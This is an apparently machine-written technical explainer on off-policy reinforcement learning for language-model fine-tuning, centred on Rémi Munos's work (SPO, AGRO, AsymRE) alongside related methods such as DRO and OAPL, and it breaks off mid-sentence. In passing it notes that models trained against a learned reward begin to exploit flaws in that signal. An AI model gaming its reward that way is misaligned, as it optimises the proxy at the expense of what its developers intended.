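# Rémi Munos on off-policy reinforcement learning for language model fine-tuning

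## Why train a language model on answers it did not just write?

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a large language model after its first training on text. The model answers prompts, a checker or a second model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning towards human preferences, which are hard to quantify, from training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the result. In both, the answers usually come from the current model, which makes the training on-policy. Off-policy training uses answers from another source, such as an older copy of the model, a different model or a person.

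Rémi Munos worked on off-policy learning long before it was applied to language models. At Google DeepMind, he was first author of *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016), which presented the Retrace algorithm and tested it on Atari games. He was also joint first author of *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which described a large distributed game-playing system. He then turned to learning from human preferences. ML Anthology's *Munos, Remi* page lists three papers on the subject from 2024 alone with "Human Preferences" or "Human Feedback" in the title.

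Four papers with colleagues at Meta followed. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) each proposed a method that accepts answers from any source. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studied how much weight to give failures produced by another policy. In *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) stored old answers and trained on them again.

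| Subject | First posted | Authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Policy Optimization (SPO) | March 2025 | Cohen, Zhang, Zheng, Tang, Munos, Synnaeve | Preprint |
| Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO) | March 2025 | Tang, Cohen, Zhang, Synnaeve, Munos | AISTATS 2026 |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) | June 2025 | Arnal, Narozniak, Cabannes, Tang, Kempe, Munos | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Experience replay | April 2026 | Arnal, Cabannes, Cohen, Kempe, Munos | ICML 2026 |

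### From a prompt to an update

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. The current policy, π, is the model being trained. The model writes an answer *y* one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability π(*y*) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

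A training step begins with a prompt, for which the model generates, say, eight answers. Each gets a reward *r*(*y*), perhaps 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then subtracts a number called the baseline, *V*, which is often the average reward of the eight. If four of them are correct, *V* is 0.5, each correct answer ends up with +0.5 and each wrong one with −0.5. This difference is the advantage. The oldest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, moves the parameters in the direction

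$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)\big].$$

The gradient ∇log π(*y*) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of the answer *y*. A positive advantage therefore makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

It looks as if the choice of *V* should matter a great deal, since it decides which answers the update pushes down. On-policy it makes no difference to the expected update. The baseline contributes

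$$V\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=V\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=V\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=V\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so a good baseline only reduces the noise that comes from estimating the expectation with a handful of samples.

When the answers come from a different distribution, the behaviour policy μ, the first factor in the sum becomes μ(*y*). It no longer cancels the π(*y*) in the denominator, so the proof fails. The remaining term is *V* times the direction that would train π to imitate μ. Because the update subtracts this term, a positive baseline pushes the model away from whatever μ tends to produce, good or bad.

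Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible answers, of which only A is correct. The current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and training adjusts these probabilities through a separate score (a logit) for each answer. On-policy, the expected update changes the scores by +0.16, −0.08 and −0.08, whatever the value of *V*. Now suppose the answers come from μ, which produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, but never C. With *V* = 0 the changes are the same as before, but with *V* = 0.5 they are +0.16, −0.28 and +0.12. The wrong answer C becomes more likely even though μ never produces it, because the large update against B also raises the scores of the other answers.

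Most training of this kind also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, a frozen copy of which serves as the reference model, π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over answers *y* sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that are rare under π_ref. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert explains that preference training uses such a restraint because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model can overfit to it. The reference model is used only to measure how far π has moved. The training answers come from μ, which need not be the same as π_ref.

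### What stale answers could save

Strict on-policy training can use each answer for only one update before discarding it, because the update changes π and the answer then belongs to an older policy. This is wasteful, since generating answers can take over 80% of the training budget, according to *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of the replay paper.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues point out that in code generation, web tasks or human feedback, a reward can take minutes or even hours to arrive. A strictly on-policy system has to wait for the whole batch of rewards and update the model before it can generate more answers. Coordinating the processors that generate with those that train also often leaves hardware underused. So in practice few systems are strictly on-policy. Most generate and train in parallel, and the model has usually changed a little by the time an answer reaches the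 trainer.

IMPALA had the same lag by design in 2018. Its actors, the machines that played the games, sent experience to a central learner that could be several updates ahead of them. Tolerating this lag allowed Espeholt and colleagues to reach 250,000 game frames per second, over 30 times the speed of an earlier method on a single machine.

Cohen and colleagues argue that standard on-policy methods make poor use of correct solutions to hard problems. A model may need thousands of attempts at a difficult prompt to produce one correct solution. The method makes one small update from that solution and discards it, so the next training run has to find it again. The logs of an earlier run may already contain a solution, or a human expert may have written one, but the method has no good way to use it.

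None of this has changed general practice much. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey from June 2026, still describes the field as "almost entirely on-policy", an approach it calls simple but data-inefficient.

### The evidence for fresh answers

Munos helped document good reasons for the habit. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which he coauthored, compared two ways of training on human preferences. The offline version learned from a fixed set of answer pairs collected beforehand. The online version sampled new pairs from the current policy, and a preference model picked the winner of each. Both used the same loss, which widens the gap in log-probability between the winning and losing answers, measured relative to the reference model, towards a fixed target.

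The online version had no extra human feedback to give it an advantage, because its preference model had learned from the same fixed pairs that the offline version used. The comparison also controlled for how far each model had moved from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons), performance first rose with the divergence and then fell as the models began to exploit flaws in their training signal. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and had a higher peak on every dataset, though by less on two of them. Offline training even had an advantage in tuning, because its results pooled many hyperparameter settings while online training used one fixed set.

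The team then tested possible explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower coverage of the fixed dataset nor the quality of its answers accounted for it convincingly. The gap persisted with larger models and with a loss that did not contrast pairs. Offline training made the policies better at telling winning answers from losing ones but worse at producing good answers. It helped to build the offline dataset from answers close to what the starting model would produce.

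That last result suggests that much of the harm comes from the distance between μ and π. The study compares fresh samples with a fixed dataset, which is very different from comparing them with answers a few updates old. Its experiments used preference losses on open datasets, with models that were not state of the art even in 2024, and did not test REINFORCE-style training on verifiable problems.

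Later studies disagree about how much off-policy data harms training. In *SIMPLEMIX*, a study of preference learning, Li and Khashabi found that on-policy data was particularly effective for mathematics and coding, while off-policy data did better on subjective tasks such as creative writing. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) keeps its training data nearly on-policy, on the grounds that a model's output distribution is highly sensitive to its parameters and a mismatch can degrade learning. But Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) report that GRPO, a widely used method, deteriorates on stale answers, while their modified version trains on answers at least 256 updates old without losing performance. If this result holds up, much of the problem comes from the algorithm rather than the data.

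### Importance ratios, and what goes wrong with them

The classical fix is to multiply the contribution of each answer from μ by the importance ratio π(*y*)/μ(*y*), which gives more weight to answers that the current policy π would produce more often than μ. If μ gives some probability to every answer that π might produce, the weighted average over answers from μ equals, in expectation, the plain average over answers from π. The proof about the baseline also holds again.

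The ratio for a whole answer is the product of one ratio per token, so even a small change in the policy can make it very large or very small. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 on every token gives a product of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. Real ratios differ from token to token and partly cancel, but their products can still vary so much across a batch that one or two answers dominate the update. Munos and colleagues noted in 2016 that the variance of estimates weighted this way can even be infinite. For an answer that a person wrote, there is also no μ(*y*) to divide by.

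Retrace deals with the explosion by capping each ratio at 1. The algorithm learns a value function, an estimate of the future reward that follows from each action. When a later reward differs from the prediction, Retrace corrects the earlier estimates, and it weights each correction by a product of factors

$$c_t=\lambda\min(1,\rho_t),$$

where ρ_t is the importance ratio of the action that the agent took at step *t*, and λ a setting between 0 and 1. No factor exceeds 1, so the product cannot blow up. The cap does not bias the final estimate either. Once the value function is correct, the expected corrections are zero whatever their weights, and the weights affect only how fast learning gets there. Munos and colleagues proved convergence for any pair of policies.

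IMPALA's version, V-trace, has a second cap, on the weight of the prediction error. Unlike the first cap, this one changes what the system learns, which becomes the value of a policy somewhere between μ and π.

Retrace is hard to use on long answers, because capping each ratio at 1 keeps the product of the ratios from exploding but not from vanishing. If half of an answer's 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.01 and half have 0.99, the uncapped product is about 0.95. With the cap (and λ = 1) it falls to about 0.007, so hardly any information from the end of the answer reaches its beginning. Retrace also needs a learned value function, and Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues note that methods that rely on one often work poorly with language models.

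Most people fine-tune language models with PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both methods avoid the long product by treating each token's ratio separately, and they clip each ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. With those limits, a token in an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 20% more likely than when μ produced it. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once it is more than 20% less likely. PPO usually gets its baseline from a learned value model, which takes up a lot of memory. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, as in the example of the eight answers above.

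Clipping is suited to keeping updates small when μ is a slightly older copy of π. It helps little when the answers come from a μ that is very different from π. If a correct solution contains a token that μ favoured but π now gives only a thousandth of that probability, the ratio of 0.001 multiplies the gradient, and the model learns almost nothing from the step that could have taught it the most.

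The core updates of SPO, AGRO and AsymRE contain no importance ratios. SPO and AGRO rely instead on a condition that the best KL-penalised policy satisfies for every possible answer. AsymRE keeps the uncorrected REINFORCE update and uses the baseline, which does not bias the gradient in on-policy training, as its main tuning parameter.

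## How can a model learn from any answer, whoever wrote it?

The condition comes from an exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which researchers knew well before SPO and AGRO. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

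The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can build the policy this way directly, because *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log Z=V^*.$$

The right-hand side is the value of the prompt, which is unknown but does not depend on *y*. So the left-hand side, the reward minus a penalty for that one answer, must be the same for every answer to the prompt. If two answers give different numbers, the policy is not yet optimal.

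The two answers can come from any source. The check uses each answer's reward and its probability under π and π_ref, which the two models can compute for any text. It doesn't use μ(*y*), so it can handle a solution written by a person as easily as one from the model itself.

Cohen and colleagues give a correct answer a reward of 0 and a wrong one −1, and set β to 1/ln(100,000), or about 0.087. The factor *e*^(*r*/β) is then 1 for a correct answer and 1/100,000 for a wrong one. If 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are correct, *Z* is about 0.01 and *V*\* is about −0.40. The best policy makes each correct answer about 100 times more likely and each wrong one about 1,000 times less likely, which raises the share of correct answers from 1% to 99.9%. Correct and wrong answers both pass the check, because 0 − β ln 100 and −1 + β ln 1,000 are both about −0.40.

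The probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the correct answers keep their relative frequencies. In theory, the best policy can therefore produce every correct solution that the reference model could, not just the most common one.

### Reading values off the policy

SPO applies the condition token by token. It defines the advantage of token *a*_t, and a running total of these advantages called the cumulative Q-value, as

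$$A_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid a_{<t})},\qquad Q_t=\hat V+\sum_{s=1}^{t}A_s,$$

where *V̂* is an estimate of the prompt's value. For the best policy, these quantities have a concrete meaning. Suppose the reference model finishes a half-written answer many times, and we average *e*^(*r*/β) over the results. With so small a β, this is roughly the chance of success. If adding a certain token doubles that average, the best policy makes the token twice as likely as the reference model does. *A*_t is β times the logarithm of that factor.

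*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the same identity to score the individual steps of an AI agent. The score is the log-ratio between a trained policy and its reference model.

Value-based methods normally have to learn Bellman consistency, which means that the value of a partial answer must equal a suitable average of its values after the next token. SPO's Q-values have this property whatever the parameters are. Averaging over the next token *a* in the way that suits a KL penalty gives

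$$\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q_{t+1}/\beta}=Q_t+\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}=Q_t+\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a)=Q_t,$$

since the probabilities of the next token sum to 1. Path consistency, the requirement that the advantages between two points add up to the change in Q, holds because Q is a running total.

The model now only has to learn the Q-value at the end of the answer, which should equal the reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that if this holds for every possible answer, all the earlier values are also right and the policy is optimal. In the example above, π starts as a copy of π_ref, so every advantage is zero and every answer ends with a Q-value of −0.40. Training raises this to 0 for correct answers and lowers it to −1 for wrong ones. SPO gets its values from log-probabilities, so it doesn't need the separate value model that PPO would.

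The method does need an estimate of the value, *V̂*. Before training, Cohen and colleagues sampled 800 answers per prompt from the reference model and computed *V̂* from the share that were correct. This estimate is least reliable on the hardest prompts, which motivated the method. If one answer in 2,000 is correct, a sample of 800 will probably contain none, and the estimate will be −1 when the true value is about −0.66. The regression target then requires each correct answer to become 100,000 times likelier. No policy can fit that target, because the total probability of correct answers would have to rise from 0.05% to 5,000%.

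### Better in ten attempts, worse in one

Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve competitive programming problems from CodeContests in Python. They trained for 100,000 steps with 128 answers in each batch. One SPO run used only answers from its own recent policy. In another, half of each batch came from a fixed store of answers written by the reference model, earlier SPO and PPO runs, a 70B Llama model and human contestants. The baseline was a well-tuned PPO run with the same β.

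They tested the models on CodeContests and a second collection, TACO, mainly by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers is correct. SPO's pass@10 rose steadily through training, while PPO's declined somewhat. The SPO run with stored answers did best. On pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, PPO scored highest, at 8.4%, against 6.3% for SPO with stored answers and 6.0% without.

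Cohen and colleagues attribute this to PPO soon settling on a single solution per problem, after which ten attempts solved few more problems than one attempt did. SPO improved both pass@1 and pass@10 and kept the gap between them. Which result is better depends on the use. Pass@10 matters if a program can test ten candidates and keep one that works, but a user who sees one answer cares about pass@1.

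SPO's objective does not require a lower pass@1 in exchange for diversity. With this β, if the reference model solves a prompt 1% of the time, the best policy solves it 99.9% of the time, in all the ways the reference model could. SPO scored 6% on test problems, so it was far from that policy on them, whether because it fitted slowly or because it generalised poorly.

Cohen and colleagues also report an 85% speedup in wall-clock time with SPO. Early runs showed no significant benefit from very fresh answers, so the trainer sent new weights to the generating machines only once every ten batches, instead of after each batch as for PPO. Using the stored answers also halved the number of new ones that the second run had to generate.

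Shorter runs compared variants of the method:

- A squared loss on the final Q-value learned faster than the cross-entropy loss of the main runs, so those runs may understate what SPO can do.
- Adding targets for earlier tokens, worked out backwards from the reward, made no real difference with the squared loss and did clear harm with cross-entropy.
- Measured targets for a few important tokens helped significantly. A search located the points in 50,000 answers where the chance of success jumped, and estimated that chance by finishing the answer ten times from each point it visited. Training on those extra completions as ordinary data gave no gain, so the benefit came from the token-level targets.

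The reference model stayed fixed throughout because replacing it would have required new estimates of every prompt's value. Cohen and colleagues expect updating it would improve both pass@1 and pass@10.

The evidence that SPO can learn from anyone's answers has a large gap. Cohen and colleagues removed every incorrect answer from the stored data, so they did not test whether SPO can learn from the failures of other models or people. They also did not compare SPO with simply imitating the same correct solutions, which might have captured much of the benefit.

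### Comparing answers with one another

AGRO avoids estimating the prompt's value in advance. Write *R*(*y*) for the regularised reward, *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)). The best policy gives every answer the same *R*, and a set of equal numbers has zero variance. Tang and colleagues therefore minimise

$$L(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\big].$$

Only the best policy makes this zero, provided that μ can produce every answer that the reference model can. If *R* is constant everywhere, π must be proportional to π_ref *e*^(*r*/β), and because probabilities sum to 1, only one policy satisfies this condition.

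With *n* answers to a prompt, whose average regularised reward is *R̄*, a step that reduces the loss moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R(y_i)-\bar R\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

This is close to REINFORCE with the group's average as its baseline, except that each answer's reward includes its penalty. As a correct answer becomes more likely, its penalty grows, and its contribution to the update shrinks to zero once its *R* equals that of the other answers.

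When the answers come from π itself, the expected update equals, up to the factor β, the gradient of expected reward minus the KL penalty. Off-policy, the two methods differ because the ordinary one averages the reward term over answers from μ but the KL penalty over answers from π. These terms generally don't cancel at the best policy, so training goes past it or stops short.

Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1. The best policy gives the right answer 73% of the time. With the ordinary update, using the average reward as baseline, the policy settles at about 59% if μ is right 10% of the time. If μ is right half the time, the reward term is always larger than the penalty term, and the policy moves toward 100%. AGRO's update is zero only at 73% in both cases, because every term in its sum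 is zero there, whatever weight μ gives it.

Tang and colleagues tested AGRO on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and report better results than baseline methods in both on-policy and off-policy training. The theory predicts a difference off-policy, but the variance argument gives no reason to expect an advantage over an ordinary KL-penalised gradient on-policy, where the expected updates are the same.

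### When there is only one answer per prompt

A group average requires several answers to the same prompt, and much real feedback does not come that way. A chatbot user typically sees one reply and gives it a thumbs up or down. Munos had worked on this case a year earlier at Google DeepMind, as a coauthor of *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, in which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). Its loss is

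$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(r(y)-V-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2\Big],$$

and a second neural network learns *V* for each prompt while the policy trains. For any given policy, the best *V* is the average of *R* over μ's answers, and putting that average into the formula turns it into AGRO's variance. SPO with a squared loss minimises the same expression too, with *V* fixed at its estimate from the 800 samples.

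*V* reduces noise, but Richemond and colleagues stress that it also affects bias. When training is off-policy, omitting *V* or replacing it with another number biases the update, for the reason the first section gave about baselines. They also note that DRO's penalty, the squared log-ratio on the sampled answers, has the same gradient as the KL divergence only when training is on-policy.

Richemond and colleagues used DRO to train T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored replies. They compared DRO with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which also learns from single replies but assumes the same constant for every prompt in a batch. With another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, DRO's replies beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. In shorter runs, DRO's replies beat the starting model's 76.6% of the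 time when the policy and value had separate networks, but only 55.5% when they shared one. SPO and AGRO avoid the extra memory that a separate value network needs. Richemond and colleagues call their study limited in tasks and scale, and it measured judged helpfulness, not success on problems with a checkable answer.

Their uniqueness proof requires that μ and the reference model can produce the same answers, a condition that matters for all these methods. Confirming that a policy is right requires checking the full set of answers, although any single answer can be enough to show that it is wrong. The prompt in the first section had answers A, B and C. If μ never produces C, AGRO's loss is zero as soon as A and B have the same regularised reward. This fixes only the ratio of their probabilities, so C could have a probability of 1% or 99%. DRO has the same problem because its *V* adjusts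 to the policy. SPO does better if its estimate of the value is accurate, because a known *V*\* fixes the probabilities of A and B themselves and hence the total left for all unseen answers. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers to a prompt, so in practice the data alone never determines the whole policy.

### Letting the reference model move

The most extensive test of this approach on reasoning problems came from researchers at Cornell, Databricks and Harvard. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula but use the model that generated the answers as the reference model. Their method, OAPL, generates answers with a frozen copy of the policy, trains on them for many steps, then replaces the copy with the current policy and discards the old answers. Since μ and π_ref are now the same model, a group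 of *G* answers to a prompt is enough to estimate its value:

$$\hat V=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(y_i)/\beta}.$$

This is close to the group's average reward when β is large and to the best reward in the group when β is small. The loss is again the squared difference between *r* − *V̂* and β times the log-ratio.

The ratio here is the one that importance sampling would multiply by, but taking its logarithm turns the product of 21,000 from the first section into a sum of about 10. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution, moving the sampling policy's probability from a multiplicative weight into a log-ratio.

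For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 reasoning model with OAPL and replaced the copy generating the answers every 50 steps. The GRPO baseline trained on answers at most one step old and used importance ratios to correct for the lag. Across three runs of each method, OAPL still scored higher on three sets of competition problems at pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10. The variety of answers collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. OAPL also remained stable with 100 steps between replacements.

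For programming, Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, a public 14B model trained with a version of GRPO. OAPL started from the same base model and used only two rounds of generated answers, with about 400 updates between them. It equalled or slightly beat DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench with about 200,000 training answers instead of 650,000. The comparison is somewhat favourable to OAPL because they reported the best of four checkpoints and used a lower score for DeepCoder than the 60.6% its developers had published, which they could not reproduce.

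OAPL did not show SPO's trade-off between one attempt and ten. On the mathematics problems, it improved on the base model at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. The moving reference model probably contributed, as Cohen and colleagues had predicted for SPO, though the models, tasks and losses also differed. However, each time the reference moves, it loosens the restraint that keeps the model close to the original. If every round reached its optimum, two rounds would multiply an answer's probability by *e*^(2*r*/β) relative to the original model. This may be harmless for problems with a checkable answer, but it is riskier with a learned reward that a model can exploit.

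OAPL's results also support a narrower claim than its theory. All the training answers came from slightly older versions of the same model, so the results show that stale answers are usable, but not whether answers from other sources are. The training answers did include failures, unlike SPO's stored data, because Ritter and colleagues removed only the prompts for which every answer was wrong. They also used one value of β to estimate *V̂* and another in the loss, so the guarantee that the minimum is the best KL-penalised policy no longer holds exactly. Others have nonetheless adopted the method. *KARL* (2026) used it to train agents that search for and combine information, and reused the same answers across several training runs.

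*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) expands the square in OAPL's loss to get each answer's log-probability weighted by its advantage, minus a squared penalty on the log-ratio. Changing the advantage gives other methods in the same family, which differ from OAPL only in the number they subtract from the reward.

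## How much should a model learn from another model's failures?

In AsymRE (Asymmetric REINFORCE), the number subtracted from the reward is the only thing left to choose. The method has no reference model, KL penalty or importance ratio. Training raises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big],$$

which is the log-probability of μ's answers weighted by their advantage. If rewards are 0 and 1, *V* = 0 gives failures no weight, and the model simply imitates μ's successes. With *V* = 1 the successes drop out, and the model learns only from failures.

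Arnal and colleagues' intuition was that making a wrong answer less likely helps on-policy, because the model currently makes that mistake. A wrong answer from another policy may be one the model would hardly ever give, so suppressing it further would help little. They therefore expected a lower baseline to work better off-policy. But *J* is not the expected reward, so it was unclear what this training would produce.

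### Where training ends up

Their first theorem covers an idealised model with a finite list of answers and a separate logit for each. Every answer has some probability under μ, and the updates contain no sampling noise. Write *V*^μ for the average reward of μ's answers. If *V* is below *V*^μ, the policy converges to

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau\big)^+}{V^\mu-V},$$

where (*x*)^+ means *x* or zero, whichever is larger, and the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer survives only if μ(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*) exceeds τ, so training can eliminate a good answer just because μ rarely produced it. Raising *V* can only shrink the set of survivors.

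When *V* reaches *V*^μ, this set suddenly shrinks to the answer with the largest μ(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*), or to several answers if they tie. Above *V*^μ, the policy typically also ends up with a single answer, and which one depends on where the policy started.

The second theorem concerns repeated rounds, in which each round's final policy becomes the next round's μ. As long as *V* is below *V*^μ, no round lowers the average reward. With *V* fixed, the policy concentrates exponentially fast on answers that share one reward level. That level is the highest available only if *V* is below a further threshold, which depends on μ.

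Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, poor, fair and best, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If μ gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average reward is 0.3.

| *V* | Policy after one round | Reward after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.667, 0.333) | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 0.25 | (0, 0.750, 0.250) | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

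With *V* = 0, each round doubles the odds of the best answer over the fair one, because the best answer's reward is twice as far above *V*. With *V* = 0.25, the first round helps less, but every later round triples the odds. If *V* is about 0.286 or higher, the first round eliminates the best answer permanently, because the next μ never produces it. A very low baseline is safe but slow, and at *V* = −1 each round would multiply the odds by only 1.33.

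Many reasoning tasks have only two rewards, 0 and 1, and the theorem implies that failures contribute even less on these tasks. Setting *V* = 0 already leads to a policy that is always correct and keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as μ. A higher *V* cannot increase the average reward further and may eliminate the rarer correct answers. If failures help on such tasks, it must be because they speed up learning or because training on one prompt affects others, and the theorem covers neither effect.

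### From a hundred arms to language models

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a bandit problem, a choice among 100 options ("arms") with rewards between 0 and 1. μ gave some arms much higher probability than others, and its average reward was about 0.54. In a single long round, results tended to improve as *V* approached a value somewhat below this average, but no setting achieved more than about 0.89, although the best arm's reward was 0.999. Once *V* reached the average, only one arm remained in use.

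They then ran 40 rounds of 500 updates each. Baselines below the average improved the policy every round, while those at or above it left the policy stuck on a suboptimal arm. Baselines just below the average (0.525 and 0.54) led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less.

For language models, a single *V* would be too high for some prompts and needlessly low for others. Arnal and colleagues therefore sampled eight answers per prompt and set *V* to the group's average reward plus a shift, δ*V*, so the critical value is δ*V* = 0 for every prompt. They trained Llama 8B, Llama 3B and Qwen 3B on MATH and on 142,000 competition-level problems from NuminaMath. They generated the answers with a copy of the model that they refreshed every 250 updates.

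With a negative shift to the baseline, training accuracy tended to rise as the shift approached zero, and test accuracy showed a weaker version of the same trend. At zero and above, both collapsed, and larger shifts brought the collapse sooner. At exactly zero, the collapse came only at the end of the run, so a shorter experiment could have missed it. Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 8B on MATH seven times with no shift and seven times with a shift of −0.1. All seven runs with no shift collapsed, while training with the −0.1 shift was stable.

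This is a small change. The rewards were −1 and 1, so 0.1 equals 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If four of the eight answers are correct, the advantages change from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9.

The theory only partly explains the collapse. It predicts a loss of variety at the threshold, but a policy that always gave the same correct answer to a prompt would still earn full reward on it. Arnal and colleagues argue that a language model needs variety to handle many different prompts. They found that entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its choices, fell faster with higher baselines. This is consistent with their explanation but does not show that lost variety caused the collapse. The second theorem keeps *V* fixed while μ improves, so the margin below the average grows. In the language model runs, the margin stayed constant, so the theorem's condition for reaching the best answers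 does not carry over directly.

With a shift of −0.1, AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher test accuracy. Arnal and colleagues say that definitive conclusions would need further testing.

### Another reading: imitating the older policy

Lowering the baseline by δ splits the objective into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-V+\delta)\log\pi\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-V)\log\pi\big]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\log\pi\big].$$

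The last term trains π to imitate all of μ's answers, right or wrong. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, use this split to explain AsymRE as REINFORCE plus a regulariser. With many samples, the regulariser equals a penalty of δ times the KL divergence of π from μ, averaged over μ's answers. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, had already proved in March 2025 that a negative baseline pulls π towards μ and a positive one pushes it away.

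The split also helps explain the threshold. Compared with REINFORCE using the average reward as its baseline, the update has an extra pull towards μ of strength *V*^μ − *V*. This pull weakens as *V* rises, vanishes at *V*^μ and becomes a push away from μ above that.

Yao and colleagues say that their rationale differs substantially from the original one. The two are mathematically compatible, because giving failures less weight and adding imitation are the same change to the update. But only the imitation rationale explains what happens on prompts where every answer is wrong. The group average is then −1 and the lowered baseline −1.1, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.1. Unless the training code filters out such prompts, AsymRE makes all eight wrong answers more likely.

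The imitation account also suggests being more selective about which answers to imitate. Yao and colleagues tried weighting each answer by the exponential of its advantage, which adds an imitation term that favours high-reward answers. On mathematics problems, a 7B Qwen model trained this way got higher rewards than one trained with GRPO, while moving a similar distance from the starting model.

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) relate the shift to pessimism, the offline reinforcement learning practice of assuming the worst about whatever the data does not cover. They analyse a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty. Without the shift, their guarantee requires data that covers every policy the model could represent. Adding the shift lets the learned policy compete with any given policy that the data covers well. In the proof, the shift shrinks in proportion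 to 1/√*n* as the number of prompts *n* grows, so the result does not support using a shift of 0.1 for datasets of every size.

### AGRO without its penalty

If β is set to 0 inside the regularised reward, AGRO's update is the same as REINFORCE with the group-mean baseline, except for its scale. All seven runs collapsed in that setting.

AGRO therefore depends on its KL penalty for stability off-policy. Cao and colleagues prove that with neither a KL penalty nor importance ratios for whole answers, such updates generally change the policy even if it is already the best one. In the three-answer example, if the reference model equals μ and β is 0.5, AGRO's optimum gives the answers probabilities of about 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, whereas the unpenalised update keeps only the fair answer. If β is very small, AGRO's update stays close to the unpenalised one until π has moved far from the reference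 model.

### Letting failures fade

Le Roux and colleagues developed their method, TOPR, at about the same time as AsymRE. It also treats successes and failures differently, but it does so with importance ratios. Its update is

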